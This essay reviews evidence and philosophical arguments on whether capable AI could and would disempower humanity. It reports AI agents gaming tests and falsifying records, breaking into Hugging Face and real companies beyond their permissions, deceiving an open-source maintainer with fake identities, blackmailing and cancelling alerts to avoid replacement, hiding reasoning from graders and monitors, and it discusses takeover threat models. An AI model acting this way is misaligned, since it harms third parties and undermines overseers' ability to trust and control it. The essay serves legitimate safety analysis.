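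OpenAI measured Astra's abilities in a less restricted version than the one most customers use. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company also warned that its safeguards might block legitimate work. In a test of attempts to trick models into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for the previous model. These safeguards mostly limit what customers can do with Astra and offer less protection if the model itself misbehaves inside the company. This is one reason OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a Critical model while it is still in development.

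These findings differ in how much outside support they have. AISI ran its own tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Hong and colleagues were also independent of the companies whose models they tested, although their funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. OpenAI's announcement names no outside organisation that has confirmed the Critical rating. Anthropic concluded in September that a newer model, Mythos 5.1, also fell short of CB-2. It relied heavily on the opinions of a few experts and disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities.

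A company rating its own product could err in either direction, because a high rating advertises the product's power but also delays its release, as happened with Astra. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab may eventually provide an outside check on the biological claims. But Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it may also have to defend its independence.

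### Whether physical work is the hard part

Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, thinks stories about AI and engineered viruses skip the difficult part, which is making the virus. In a CNN article that Scripps News republished, he compared this to building with Lego without the instructions. The parts have to go together in the right order and under the right conditions, and one mistake can ruin everything. He argues that if a good design were enough, developing drugs would be very easy. He also points out that plans for chemical weapons are already on the internet, yet such weapons are rare because governments control the materials and the police enforce the law.

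Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about the future of AI, replied in the same article that the AI could use people. Scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run, so he finds it easy to imagine a much smarter system tricking a scientist into making and releasing a virus. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, suggested that an AI could use an automated laboratory instead of people.

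Larsen's reply is the stronger of the two at present. It also shows a limit of the trial by Hong and colleagues, because an AI that could deceive or hire people would have no reason to choose beginners. Nobody seems to have run a laboratory trial of how much AI helps trained biologists, but skilled people do ask AI dangerous questions, whatever their reasons. Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发*, a Chinese-language report from Singapore, says that Anthropic recently disclosed five cases of prohibited use that might have supported the development of biological weapons. All the users were researchers outside the United States, and Anthropic banned their accounts.

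But a trained scientist might recognise a dangerous experiment and refuse to do it. The AI would have to hide the purpose of the work from the scientist, and perhaps from colleagues and suppliers. Xing's point about things going wrong still applies, since experts' experiments often fail too. Larsen avoids these problems by assuming a system much more intelligent than today's.

Soares's laboratory is further off. *ABC-Bench* includes one real demonstration, in which a laboratory robot successfully carried out a procedure using instructions written by an OpenAI model. This was a single procedure, and people had bought the robot, supplied the materials and set up the experiment. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself, obtaining the materials or running unsupervised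 experiments to make a dangerous organism.

A third reply is that the physical work isn't as hard as people think. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that critics lump together all skills learned by doing. They estimate that a beginner can pick up basic techniques within weeks but needs years of experience to diagnose a failure that nobody has described before. American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, so basic laboratory competence is common.

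The 2025 trial partly supports this view. More than half of the novices without AI succeeded at one task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult for this reason. But only about 6 per cent of all participants completed the three central tasks within eight weeks, even though the tasks were simpler than a real project and the laboratory and materials were already in place. Beginners may be able to manage each skill and still find the whole sequence very hard. Jia and colleagues make a good case that inexperience is a poor safeguard, but the controls on materials that Xing mentions would remain.

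### Which steps of the argument the tests reach

Premise 1 was that a capable AI could obtain the access it needed, and the hacking tests cover part of this. AISI's results show that some models can, at least sometimes, go from a foothold in a weakly protected network to complete control of it. OpenAI's account of Astra, if outsiders confirm it, would extend this to well-protected software. Neither covers access to laboratories, factories or people.

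Premise 2 is that cheap attacks would do enough damage to defeat humanity. The biology tests cover a few steps in preparing such an attack, mostly on a computer and in one case in a laboratory. None covers mass-producing a weapon, spreading it, or its effect on a whole society. Nobody could test these things safely, so evidence about them will have to keep coming from history and models.

There is almost no evidence on Premise 3, that people couldn't respond in time. AISI left defenders out of its simulations, and nobody was trying to stop the novices in the laboratory. AISI plans to add active defenders, which would provide some evidence, but only about how companies protect their networks.

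The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, gives the broadest judgement of present systems. According to Axios, it concluded early in the year that today's systems aren't capable of causing humanity to lose control. Axios writes that an AI would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. The report came out before AISI tested Mythos Preview and before OpenAI announced Astra's rating, so it is already somewhat out of date on hacking. But a 20-hour attack is much shorter than a campaign against humanity, which would probably take months or years. And because AISI's simulations didn't penalise models for setting off alarms, a model could complete all 32 steps without being able to hide what it was doing.

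## What tests and incidents show about AI agents' aims

Tests of hacking skill measure whether a model can carry out an attack when told to. In 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations that nobody had asked them to attack. These incidents are the best evidence so far of what AI agents are inclined to do, because investigators could see the agents' actions and the reasoning they wrote as they worked.

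### The attack on Hugging Face

From 7 July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve secret data, called a flag, as proof. The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be broken in the specified way, which means many agents had an impossible task, though nobody intended this.

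OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but on 8 July some of them found a way to leave one another messages. By 13 July, the main message board had about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI. About 95 per cent of the agents they studied were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. The rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, with its filters against hacking turned off.

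Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without using the specified flaw. However, they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they got the flag and fail them for cheating. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this check, but OpenAI hadn't set one up, so an agent could have passed by handing in the flag.

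This search led them to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They looked there for records of other test runs that might reveal how the scorer worked. About 700 agents took part in the attack, and most joined on 11 July. By early the next morning, they had reached private database records and private code. Many agents, including all the main coordinators, then stopped at the same moment, and the investigators couldn't establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

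At first people thought the agents were after the answers to the test. Fortune (2026) reported this in late July and quoted a Hugging Face employee as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main motive seemed to be understanding how the test was scored, more than stealing answers. They used an AI to label the reasons in the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons.

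| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure that the agents could share | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

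The scorer was the main reason for about 60 of the 100, and solutions or records of other attempts were the main reason for about 30. Damaging Hugging Face was not among the reasons. An agent studying the scorer is trying to pass without doing its task, although one looking for a solution may still be trying to do it. This fits OpenAI's description of the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The agents' interest in shared credentials is an example of an instrumental goal, since credentials are useful for many purposes.

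The agents often wrote that they did not have permission to carry out the attack. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found that ethical objections rarely made much difference, though they did change a few decisions. One agent refused to take part, and another decided against restarting or deleting Hugging Face's servers. A third vetoed a proposal to email a real researcher and ask for access to data, and the proposing agent dropped it. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

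Many agents also made sacrifices for the group. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks or crash, because the results might help others cheat. Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs could win through their numbers, assuming that copies would cooperate with one another against people. Here hundreds of copies cooperated without anyone arranging it, although an OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. The agents also interfered with one another's work, acted on wrong predictions, and stopped without finding a general way to fool the scorer.

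### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports what Anthropic found. In each incident, the model's task was to retrieve a flag from an invented target. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected. The prompt did not limit where the model could look.

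Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share a name with the fictional one. In four runs it took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. It wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but continued the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site that programmers install code from. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. Early in the run, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that its surroundings were simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

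An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later it concluded that the company was real and stopped.

In July Anthropic described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It argued that the models had a false belief about where they were and that none had pursued a goal of its own. In September Anthropic (2026) revised that account and added a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had also broken into real systems. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

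For the revised account, Anthropic mainly read the records of the models' actions and written reasoning, more thoroughly than it had in July. It also measured the models' internal activity and ran an experiment called resampling, in which researchers restart a model from a point in the record, change the evidence it sees, and check whether it acts differently. If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought it was in a simulation, stronger evidence that its situation was real should have made it attack less. Such evidence made it more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its belief in a simulation therefore looks more like an excuse for the attacks than their cause.

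The other two models responded differently. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model, which had seemed the best behaved of the three, continued the attack in most reruns, so its earlier decision to stop may have been luck.

Anthropic now attributes the incidents to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is doing, and to "recklessness", a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. The company found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. Anthropic is judging its own products, but it has agreed to let METR investigate independently, and the September account is more critical of the company than the July one.

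### The British institute's 122 runs

AISI had a similar problem in July, which it described in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for two, both in a single run. That leaves nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5:

9 ÷ 43 ≈ 21 per cent

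This doesn't show how often agents misbehave in general. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. The runs weren't fully independent, because an agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI had also switched off the developers' safety filters and deliberately allowed internet access.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's volunteer maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm from the attempt.

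AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete the challenge, and that the deception was a by-product. A mistake in some of the prompts had made it seem that no permitted solution existed, which may have pushed the agents towards unusual methods. But some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI hadn't told the agents not to deceive people online, because it hadn't thought that necessary.

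Anthropic reported that its models did not try to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents in the four incidents it studied. In AISI's test, however, Mythos 5 did hide evidence. A model's behavior in a few incidents is therefore weak support for a claim about what the model is like.

Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off the developers' products. A company might exaggerate for that reason, but AISI sells no AI models, and in its report it blames its own test design as well as the agents.

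### Blackmail at an invented company

Before these incidents, the best-known evidence of harmful aims came from *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments Anthropic published in 2025. The researchers gave each model control of an email account at a fictional company, usually with a goal such as promoting American industry. The model then read emails revealing that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair.

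Many models threatened to expose the executive's affair unless he cancelled the replacement. *Agentic Misalignment* (Sluijs, 2026), a second-hand summary of the research, gives the highest rate among 16 models as 96 runs out of 100. In another version, models leaked confidential documents to a rival organisation whose aims matched their own. In the most extreme version, the executive was trapped in a room without enough oxygen, and a majority of the models cancelled the emergency alert in at least some runs.

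The researchers tested the threat of replacement and conflict over goals separately. Some models turned to blackmail when they faced replacement but had no conflict with the company over goals, and some leaked documents over such a conflict when they faced no threat of replacement. With neither pressure, the models almost never did anything harmful. Telling them not to endanger people or exploit personal information made harmful behavior less common but didn't eliminate it.

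Critics said the settings were contrived, and the researchers partly agreed. They had deliberately closed off harmless ways for the model to achieve its goals. The affair was also one of very few facts in the emails, which made it an obvious means of blackmail. In 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI criticised research into AI "scheming" more broadly, comparing it with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers read too much into striking anecdotes and often lacked proper controls. Researchers can't infer how often models would blackmail people in ordinary offices from a high rate in one invented office.

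One result suggests that the models responded to how artificial the situation looked. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it described the situation as real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it described the situation as a test. If that pattern is general, tests that look artificial would make models seem safer than they are. But in 2026 Mythos 5 attacked real systems while describing them as simulated.

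Part of the criticism doesn't apply to the 2026 incidents, because nobody designed those tests to tempt a model into wrongdoing and the victims were real. But the incidents don't confirm the finding about replacement. None of the accounts describes an agent harming anyone to avoid being replaced, and on the message board some agents agreed to experiments that could end their own runs.

Anthropic based its more recent experiments on the incidents instead of an imagined office. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 case, with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after writing that the setting was a simulation. They were right, so the 30 per cent figure may be a poor guide to how they would treat a real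 company.

### What written reasoning can show

Most of these conclusions about aims depend partly on reading a model's "chain of thought", the text it produces while working out what to do. The model generates this text just as it generates its final answers, and the text can leave out or misstate whatever led to the action.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They slipped hints into exam questions and picked out the cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of those cases. In the rest, its explanation looked complete but left out the hint.

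The problem has also appeared in training. According to IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Claude Mythos Preview once worked out internally how to keep a grader from noticing what it had done. It wrote none of this in its visible reasoning, so a researcher who read only that text would have missed it.

Anthropic compared Mythos 5's written reasoning with other evidence. It showed separate copies of the model individual pieces of what Mythos 5 had seen, without the rest of the context, and those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. When Anthropic questioned the model afterwards, it admitted possible harm more readily if told that no outside observer would see its answers. Measurements of its internal activity weakly suggested that it sometimes sounded more certain than it was. None of these checks is conclusive, but they all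 give some reason to doubt that the written reasoning fully reflected what the model believed. Anthropic now says that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about those beliefs in July.

Misleading reasoning can also mislead automated monitors. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's text led them to classify the setting as simulated.

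We have better grounds for trusting the reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. They worked hard to falsify the records of their actions and fool the scorer, but seemed unconcerned that anyone might read their reasoning. OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought, so they may have had little reason to learn to disguise them. The agents also often wrote that they were breaking the rules, which a model trying to look innocent wouldn't have done. The larger doubt is that Wijk and colleagues had too much text to read themselves and gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that Sol often adopted the agents' point of view uncritically, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied.

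### Task, imitation or hostility

Most of what happened in 2026 can be explained as agents pursuing a task without regard for others. They went where they expected to find something that would help them pass the test. One agent that had organised much of the earlier cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test, and appeared to lose interest when others found no connection. Opus 4.7 was sensitive to whether it had authorisation, which also fits this explanation, since an agent bent on harm wouldn't care about permission. Anthropic had reported the same pattern in April, when its risk report on Mythos Preview warned of "concerning actions to work around obstacles to task success".

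This reading is only partly reassuring. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* points out that researchers have feared this kind of failure for decades. Its extreme example is a more powerful model that is told to solve the climate crisis and considers eliminating the people who cause it. Such a model would have no hostile intent, because the deaths would be a means to an end.

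Learned imitation explains the blackmail better than it explains the hacking. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that turn on their owners to avoid being switched off. A model given a threat, a secret and a deadline may be continuing the familiar story. If so, changing details that matter to the plot but not to the model's goals should change how often it resorts to blackmail. Imitation may also have played some part in the Hugging Face attack, where agents borrowed the habits of human organisations, with "owners", "vetoes" and deadlines, and joined in because others were already doing it. But imitation of stories can't easily explain days of detailed work on a scoring program. A blackmail threat also does the same damage to its victim whether the model is imitating a villain or protecting a goal.

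Evidence of a hostile aim would be an agent doing damage that didn't help with its task, or choosing the more harmful of two equally useful methods. Investigators reported no such pattern in the Hugging Face attack, and one agent there chose to leave the servers running, which was less harmful. According to The Decoder, METR had documented 44 other cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), an unofficial summary of METR's May report and so a weak source, says that no company had found clear evidence of long-term power-seeking in systems it had put into use.

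For present systems, then, a hostile aim is the least supported explanation. But the evidence covers a narrow range of situations, because nearly all the incidents happened during hacking tests, where the agent was told to attack something. OpenAI's agreement with Wijk and colleagues also excluded the question of whether the same agents would have done something worse in different circumstances, and reading more transcripts of the July attack couldn't answer that question.

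## Whether the ability to destroy implies the wish to

Among people, the ability to kill on a large scale is very weak evidence of the wish to do it. Airline pilots, microbiologists and the engineers who run waterworks all have that ability, and almost none of them try to use it. A few hundred thousand people fly airliners for a living, but in the past fifty years investigators have blamed pilots for deliberately crashing only a handful of planes, including the Germanwings flight on which 150 people died in 2015.

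People with the skill to cause mass destruction may even tend to lack the motive. Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, points out that anyone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a stable personality and a promising career, and so has a lot to lose. The exceptions he names include Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who sent bombs through the post and evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001. Amodei fears that AI will give this level of skill to people who have the motive but would never have spent years in a laboratory.

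### Whether the human record applies to AI

That fear is about the people who use AI. The human record is reassuring about an AI acting on its own only if what restrains people would also restrain the AI. People sympathise with one another, fear prison, and live in the world they would be destroying. An AI has no career to lose. It depends on people for electricity and repairs, but that only gives it a reason to delay an attack.

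Amodei offers a better reason for hope. He writes that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the writing they train on, and that later training mostly selects among these motives. A model might therefore inherit the ordinary human reluctance to kill, though it might also inherit the character of the rare person who lacks it.

The human record also concerns separate individuals. If one person in a million would kill on a large scale given the means, the world would contain about 8,200 such people, but most would be strangers to one another and everyone else would oppose them. A million copies of one AI model, however, all come from the same training, so either nearly all of them have a dangerous tendency or hardly any do.

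For AI, then, the useful number is how many separately trained models have turned out hostile, but few models have been separately trained. Suppose researchers had examined 50 leading models and found no hostile aim in any. By the usual rule of thumb, the chance that the next one is hostile could still be as high as 3 ÷ 50, or 6 per cent. That estimate assumes the models are independent, but Amodei notes that companies use similar training methods, which could all fail in the same way. AI has nothing comparable to the good record of airline pilots, which rests on hundreds of thousands of people over decades.

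### What intelligence says about goals

The orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom set out in a 2012 paper, holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph, where a point can move along one axis without moving along the other. The thesis counts against the guess that a very intelligent machine would be kind because it would understand why killing people is wrong, and also against the guess that it would despise people for being stupid.

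Under the thesis, intelligence is skill at finding ways to reach a goal. A chess program that improves gets better at winning, but its goal stays the same. Bostrom's paperclip machine is an extreme example, since it is enormously skilled at pursuing a goal that nobody would call wise.

Some philosophers reply that any system able to seize power could also reflect on its goals, and that reflection would lead it to care about people. This could be true of some systems, but reflection has to start from something the system already cares about. Very clever people who reflect a great deal still disagree about what matters, and scientists were among the recruits of Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

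The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely each one is. Developers don't pick a model's goals at random, so the goals it ends up with depend on how they train it. The thesis shows only that intelligence doesn't guarantee that an AI will care about humanity, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that an AI probably won't.

### Removing people without hating them

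The best argument for a link between ability and danger rests on Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis and doesn't involve hatred. According to this thesis, some intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation, help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. People can get in the way of these intermediate goals. Dung concludes in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* that a capable AI with the wrong goals would try to disempower humanity, because this would help with a large range of such goals.

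Nate Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would have two reasons to remove them. Living things contain energy that it could use, and a humanity that has just built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a serious rival. Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers fell after the car arrived even though nobody had anything against them. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Most of the horses that remain are alive because some people enjoy having them around.

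Whether an AI would act on such reasons depends on the alternatives. Sienicki and Sienicki put this as a comparison, in which an AI's decision rule favours an action only if the expected result, after all the costs, is better than the expected result of doing something else. Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose an AI cares only about finishing a project. If it leaves people alone, they might interfere, so it has a 90 per cent chance of finishing. If it removes them, its chance rises to 99 per cent. If it tries to remove them and fails, they switch it off and the project fails too. Where *p* is its chance of winning, an attack is the better choice when:

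0.99 × *p* > 0.90, or *p* > 0.91

Such an AI would attack only if it was more than 91 per cent sure of winning. Now suppose it also cares about people's survival, and values that a tenth as much as the project. Even if it were certain to win, it would do better to leave them alone:

Attack: 0.99

Leave people alone: 0.90 + 0.10 = 1.00

Much of the philosophical dispute is about how likely the AI is to win, how much it would gain, and how much it cares about anything besides its project.

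### From useful power to catastrophic power

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the usual case for AI being dangerous skips two steps. First, power may be useful for many goals, but it doesn't follow that agents will pursue it, because they usually have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others for one. Second, even if they do pursue power, they may not pursue enough to permanently take control from humanity. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. Very few people want to rule the world, and most would find the prospect unappealing.

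Proponents usually answer that AI systems will have the wrong goals. Thorstad agrees that training often goes slightly wrong. In one experiment, a simulated agent rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. But wrong goals can be harmless, as they would be in an AI that valued green tea slightly too highly. The argument requires an AI that gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans, or values something else so much that nothing can outweigh it. Thorstad thinks nobody has shown that training will produce errors this large.

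Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that modern models understand morality too well to make them. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model can state a rule without following it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 often wrote that they had no permission, but carried on. Their conduct still fits his wider point, since an agent that breaks into a company to pass a test is very different from one that would overthrow humanity for the same purpose.

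### A theorem about staying switched on

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will seek power. The best-known attempt is a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which Thorstad examines in detail. The paper defines power as an agent's ability to achieve a range of possible goals. Its central idea is to count possible goals. Suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good or end up in any of 99 other lasting situations, and its goals rank all 100 in random order. Being off comes first in only 1 per cent of rankings, so 99 per cent of such agents would avoid switching themselves off.

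Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is a long way from disempowering humanity. An agent might want to stay on so that it could save whales or help people. He also shows that the same kind of counting can support the opposite conclusion. Replace the single "off" situation with a network of harmless ones, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland contains 9,900 situations, the best of all of them lies there in:

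9,900 ÷ (9,900 + 99) ≈ 99 per cent of rankings

Now almost every agent would choose to go and count sheep for ever. That result seems absurd, because a sensible agent would regard all those situations as much the same, so counting situations seems a poor guide to what agents would do. If it were a good guide, developers would have an easy way to make AI safe. Training also doesn't assign goals by shuffling them at random, so the share of shuffled goals that favour staying on is weak evidence about any particular model.

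In his 2024 paper *Instrumental Divergence*, Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, assumed for the sake of argument that an AI's goals would be random, and still found only weak support for Bostrom. He found that rational agents tend to leave less to chance, preserve their present desires and keep more choices open, but he found no tendency to acquire resources or improve themselves. As Thorstad reports, Gallow also doubts that removing humanity would keep options open, since it would leave an AI with fewer agents to interact with.

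Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, reply that Gallow mostly analyses single decisions, whereas the dangerous cases involve long sequences of them. Sequences matter because money, for example, is useful mainly for what its owner can do with it later. They add that his brief treatment of sequences doesn't contradict instrumental convergence. Even if they are right, that doesn't show that an AI would want enough power to disempower everyone.

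They also reply to the sceptics that companies have strong reasons to build AI systems with open-ended goals. More power always helps with a goal like "maximise pleasure", which has no limit in time or space, whereas "have fun tonight" needs only limited resources. They add that an AI needn't have one tidy goal to be dangerous. A system that follows a jumble of habits may still be able to plan, and by planning it would find that power is useful.

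Their answer about costs deserves the most attention. An AI won't try to disempower humanity if it would lose more than it gained by trying, and they argue that for a sufficiently superior AI the attempt "should be easy and thus not costly". The main premise of this argument about motive comes from the argument about ability. If defeating humanity would be hard, an AI that wanted power only as a means would have less reason to try. In the invented example, an AI that judged its chance of winning to be 80 per cent would leave people alone, however little it cared about them.

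An AI's ability to defeat humanity is relevant to its intent. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he thinks the claim often predicts little, because without knowing an agent's goals, one can't always tell which of its options gives it more power. He concludes that the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. A weak AI may have hardly any instrumental reasons to attack humanity, but such reasons become more relevant as its chance of winning grows.

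### Whether a stronger AI would have more reason to attack

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues in the comments on Soares's post that an extremely powerful AI might have less reason to remove people, because they could no longer threaten it. He guesses that killing everyone would increase the AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. A trillionth of what humanity has to spend is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving the environment or honouring gods that most of them don't believe in. If an AI cared about people enough to give up even that small a share of its resources, it would keep them alive.

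Soares accepts that his post assumes an AI indifferent to people and that his conclusion depends on this. He thinks making an AI care about people even slightly is almost as hard as making it fully share human values. Christiano finds this overconfident, since goals seem to form messily and an AI could easily come to care a little about the civilisation that built it. Neither can point to a relevant example, because nobody has built a system like the one they describe. But Christiano's numbers show how much Soares's argument depends on complete indifference.

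He still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at around 50 per cent, and thinks the most likely cause is conflict. An AI fighting other AIs might gain a decisive advantage by moving a few days faster, even if those days made no difference in the long run. A weaker AI might kill people because it had no reliable way to control them.

In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, Adam Bales (2024) asks what would follow if AI systems acquired great power. An AI that wants power as a means wants the ability to do things, and gaining that ability doesn't necessarily take anything from people. A scientist who cures cancer gains wealth and influence, and the patients gain too. Bales therefore looks for reasons an AI would want power over people, and suggests that it might want their labour, or might want to stop them from switching it off or building a competitor.

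Both reasons are strongest for an AI of intermediate ability, in what Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone". An AI below this zone couldn't control people, and one far above it would have little use for their work and face little threat from them. AI might pass through the zone as it improves, or the zone might not exist, if any system able to control humanity could already do without people.

AIs above the zone also pose some danger. An AI that didn't need people might change the world drastically for its own purposes, and it would have one less reason to keep them alive. Soares adds that getting rid of people might be easier than watching them forever. One commenter replies that guarding them would take almost none of a superintelligence's resources.

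Even an AI within the zone might prefer trade to war. War is risky and expensive, and countries often buy what they want from one another instead. People would retaliate if attacked, perhaps with the help of other AI systems, so paying them could be safer. Trade could still leave people dependent on an AI that controlled most of the economy. Bales distinguishes losing the ability to build a decent life from losing influence over how civilisation develops, and well-paid people might lose only that influence.

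Bales also thinks that much depends on how broad an AI's goals are. A system that wants to make as much money as possible, for ever, might have a reason to run the world, but one asked for advice on a single share trade within the next minute has none. He concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI systems to gain an extreme amount of power, and that the case for expecting this remains speculative.

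### Harm without hostility

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies events in which AI contributes to the death of all or nearly all humans according to who, if anyone, meant to kill. It shows that proving an AI bore no malice would rule out little of the danger.

| Who intends to kill | Would proof that the AI has no hostile intent rule this out? |
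|---|---|
| Nobody | No |
| A state | No |
| A company or other institution | No |
| An individual or small group | No |
| The AI itself | Only partly, because it might kill as a means to something else |

The classification covers every possibility, and in four of its five rows the AI needn't intend anyone's death. When nobody intends to kill, for example, people might die because an economy run by machines had gradually stopped growing food for them. However, the number of rows isn't evidence of how likely each kind of event is. Each case also goes in the first row that fits, so if a terrorist and an AI both meant to kill, the case would count as the terrorist's.

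Some efforts to make AI harmless could increase the danger from people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that an AI which reliably does what its operators want will also carry out their worst plans, so it would be much more useful to a dictator than one that ignored its instructions. They argue that training an AI to follow instructions must be combined with controls on who gives them, but they don't recommend building disobedient AI.

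Sienicki and Sienicki also describe failures that nobody plans. A developer may assume that the operator has checked a system, while the operator assumes that the regulator has. Companies that would all prefer to test for longer may release their products early because each expects its rivals to do the same. Each decision can look reasonable on its own, and asking what the AI wants won't reveal the problem.

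The same paper warns against assuming that an AI wants the reward used to train it. A system trained with a reward may not pursue that reward, just as a child praised for good marks may not spend its life seeking them. Worried observers make this mistake when they conclude that a system trained to win wants victory at any price, and relaxed observers make it when they conclude that a system trained to be helpful must be benevolent.

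Amodei rejects the argument that powerful AI will inevitably seek power. He calls it vague and says people mistake it for proof. He worries instead that training sometimes produces strange behaviour, some of which could be persistent and destructive. For example, an AI might decide that it was playing a video game in which it had to defeat everyone else. A few months after he wrote this, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real computers after persuading itself that they were part of a simulation.

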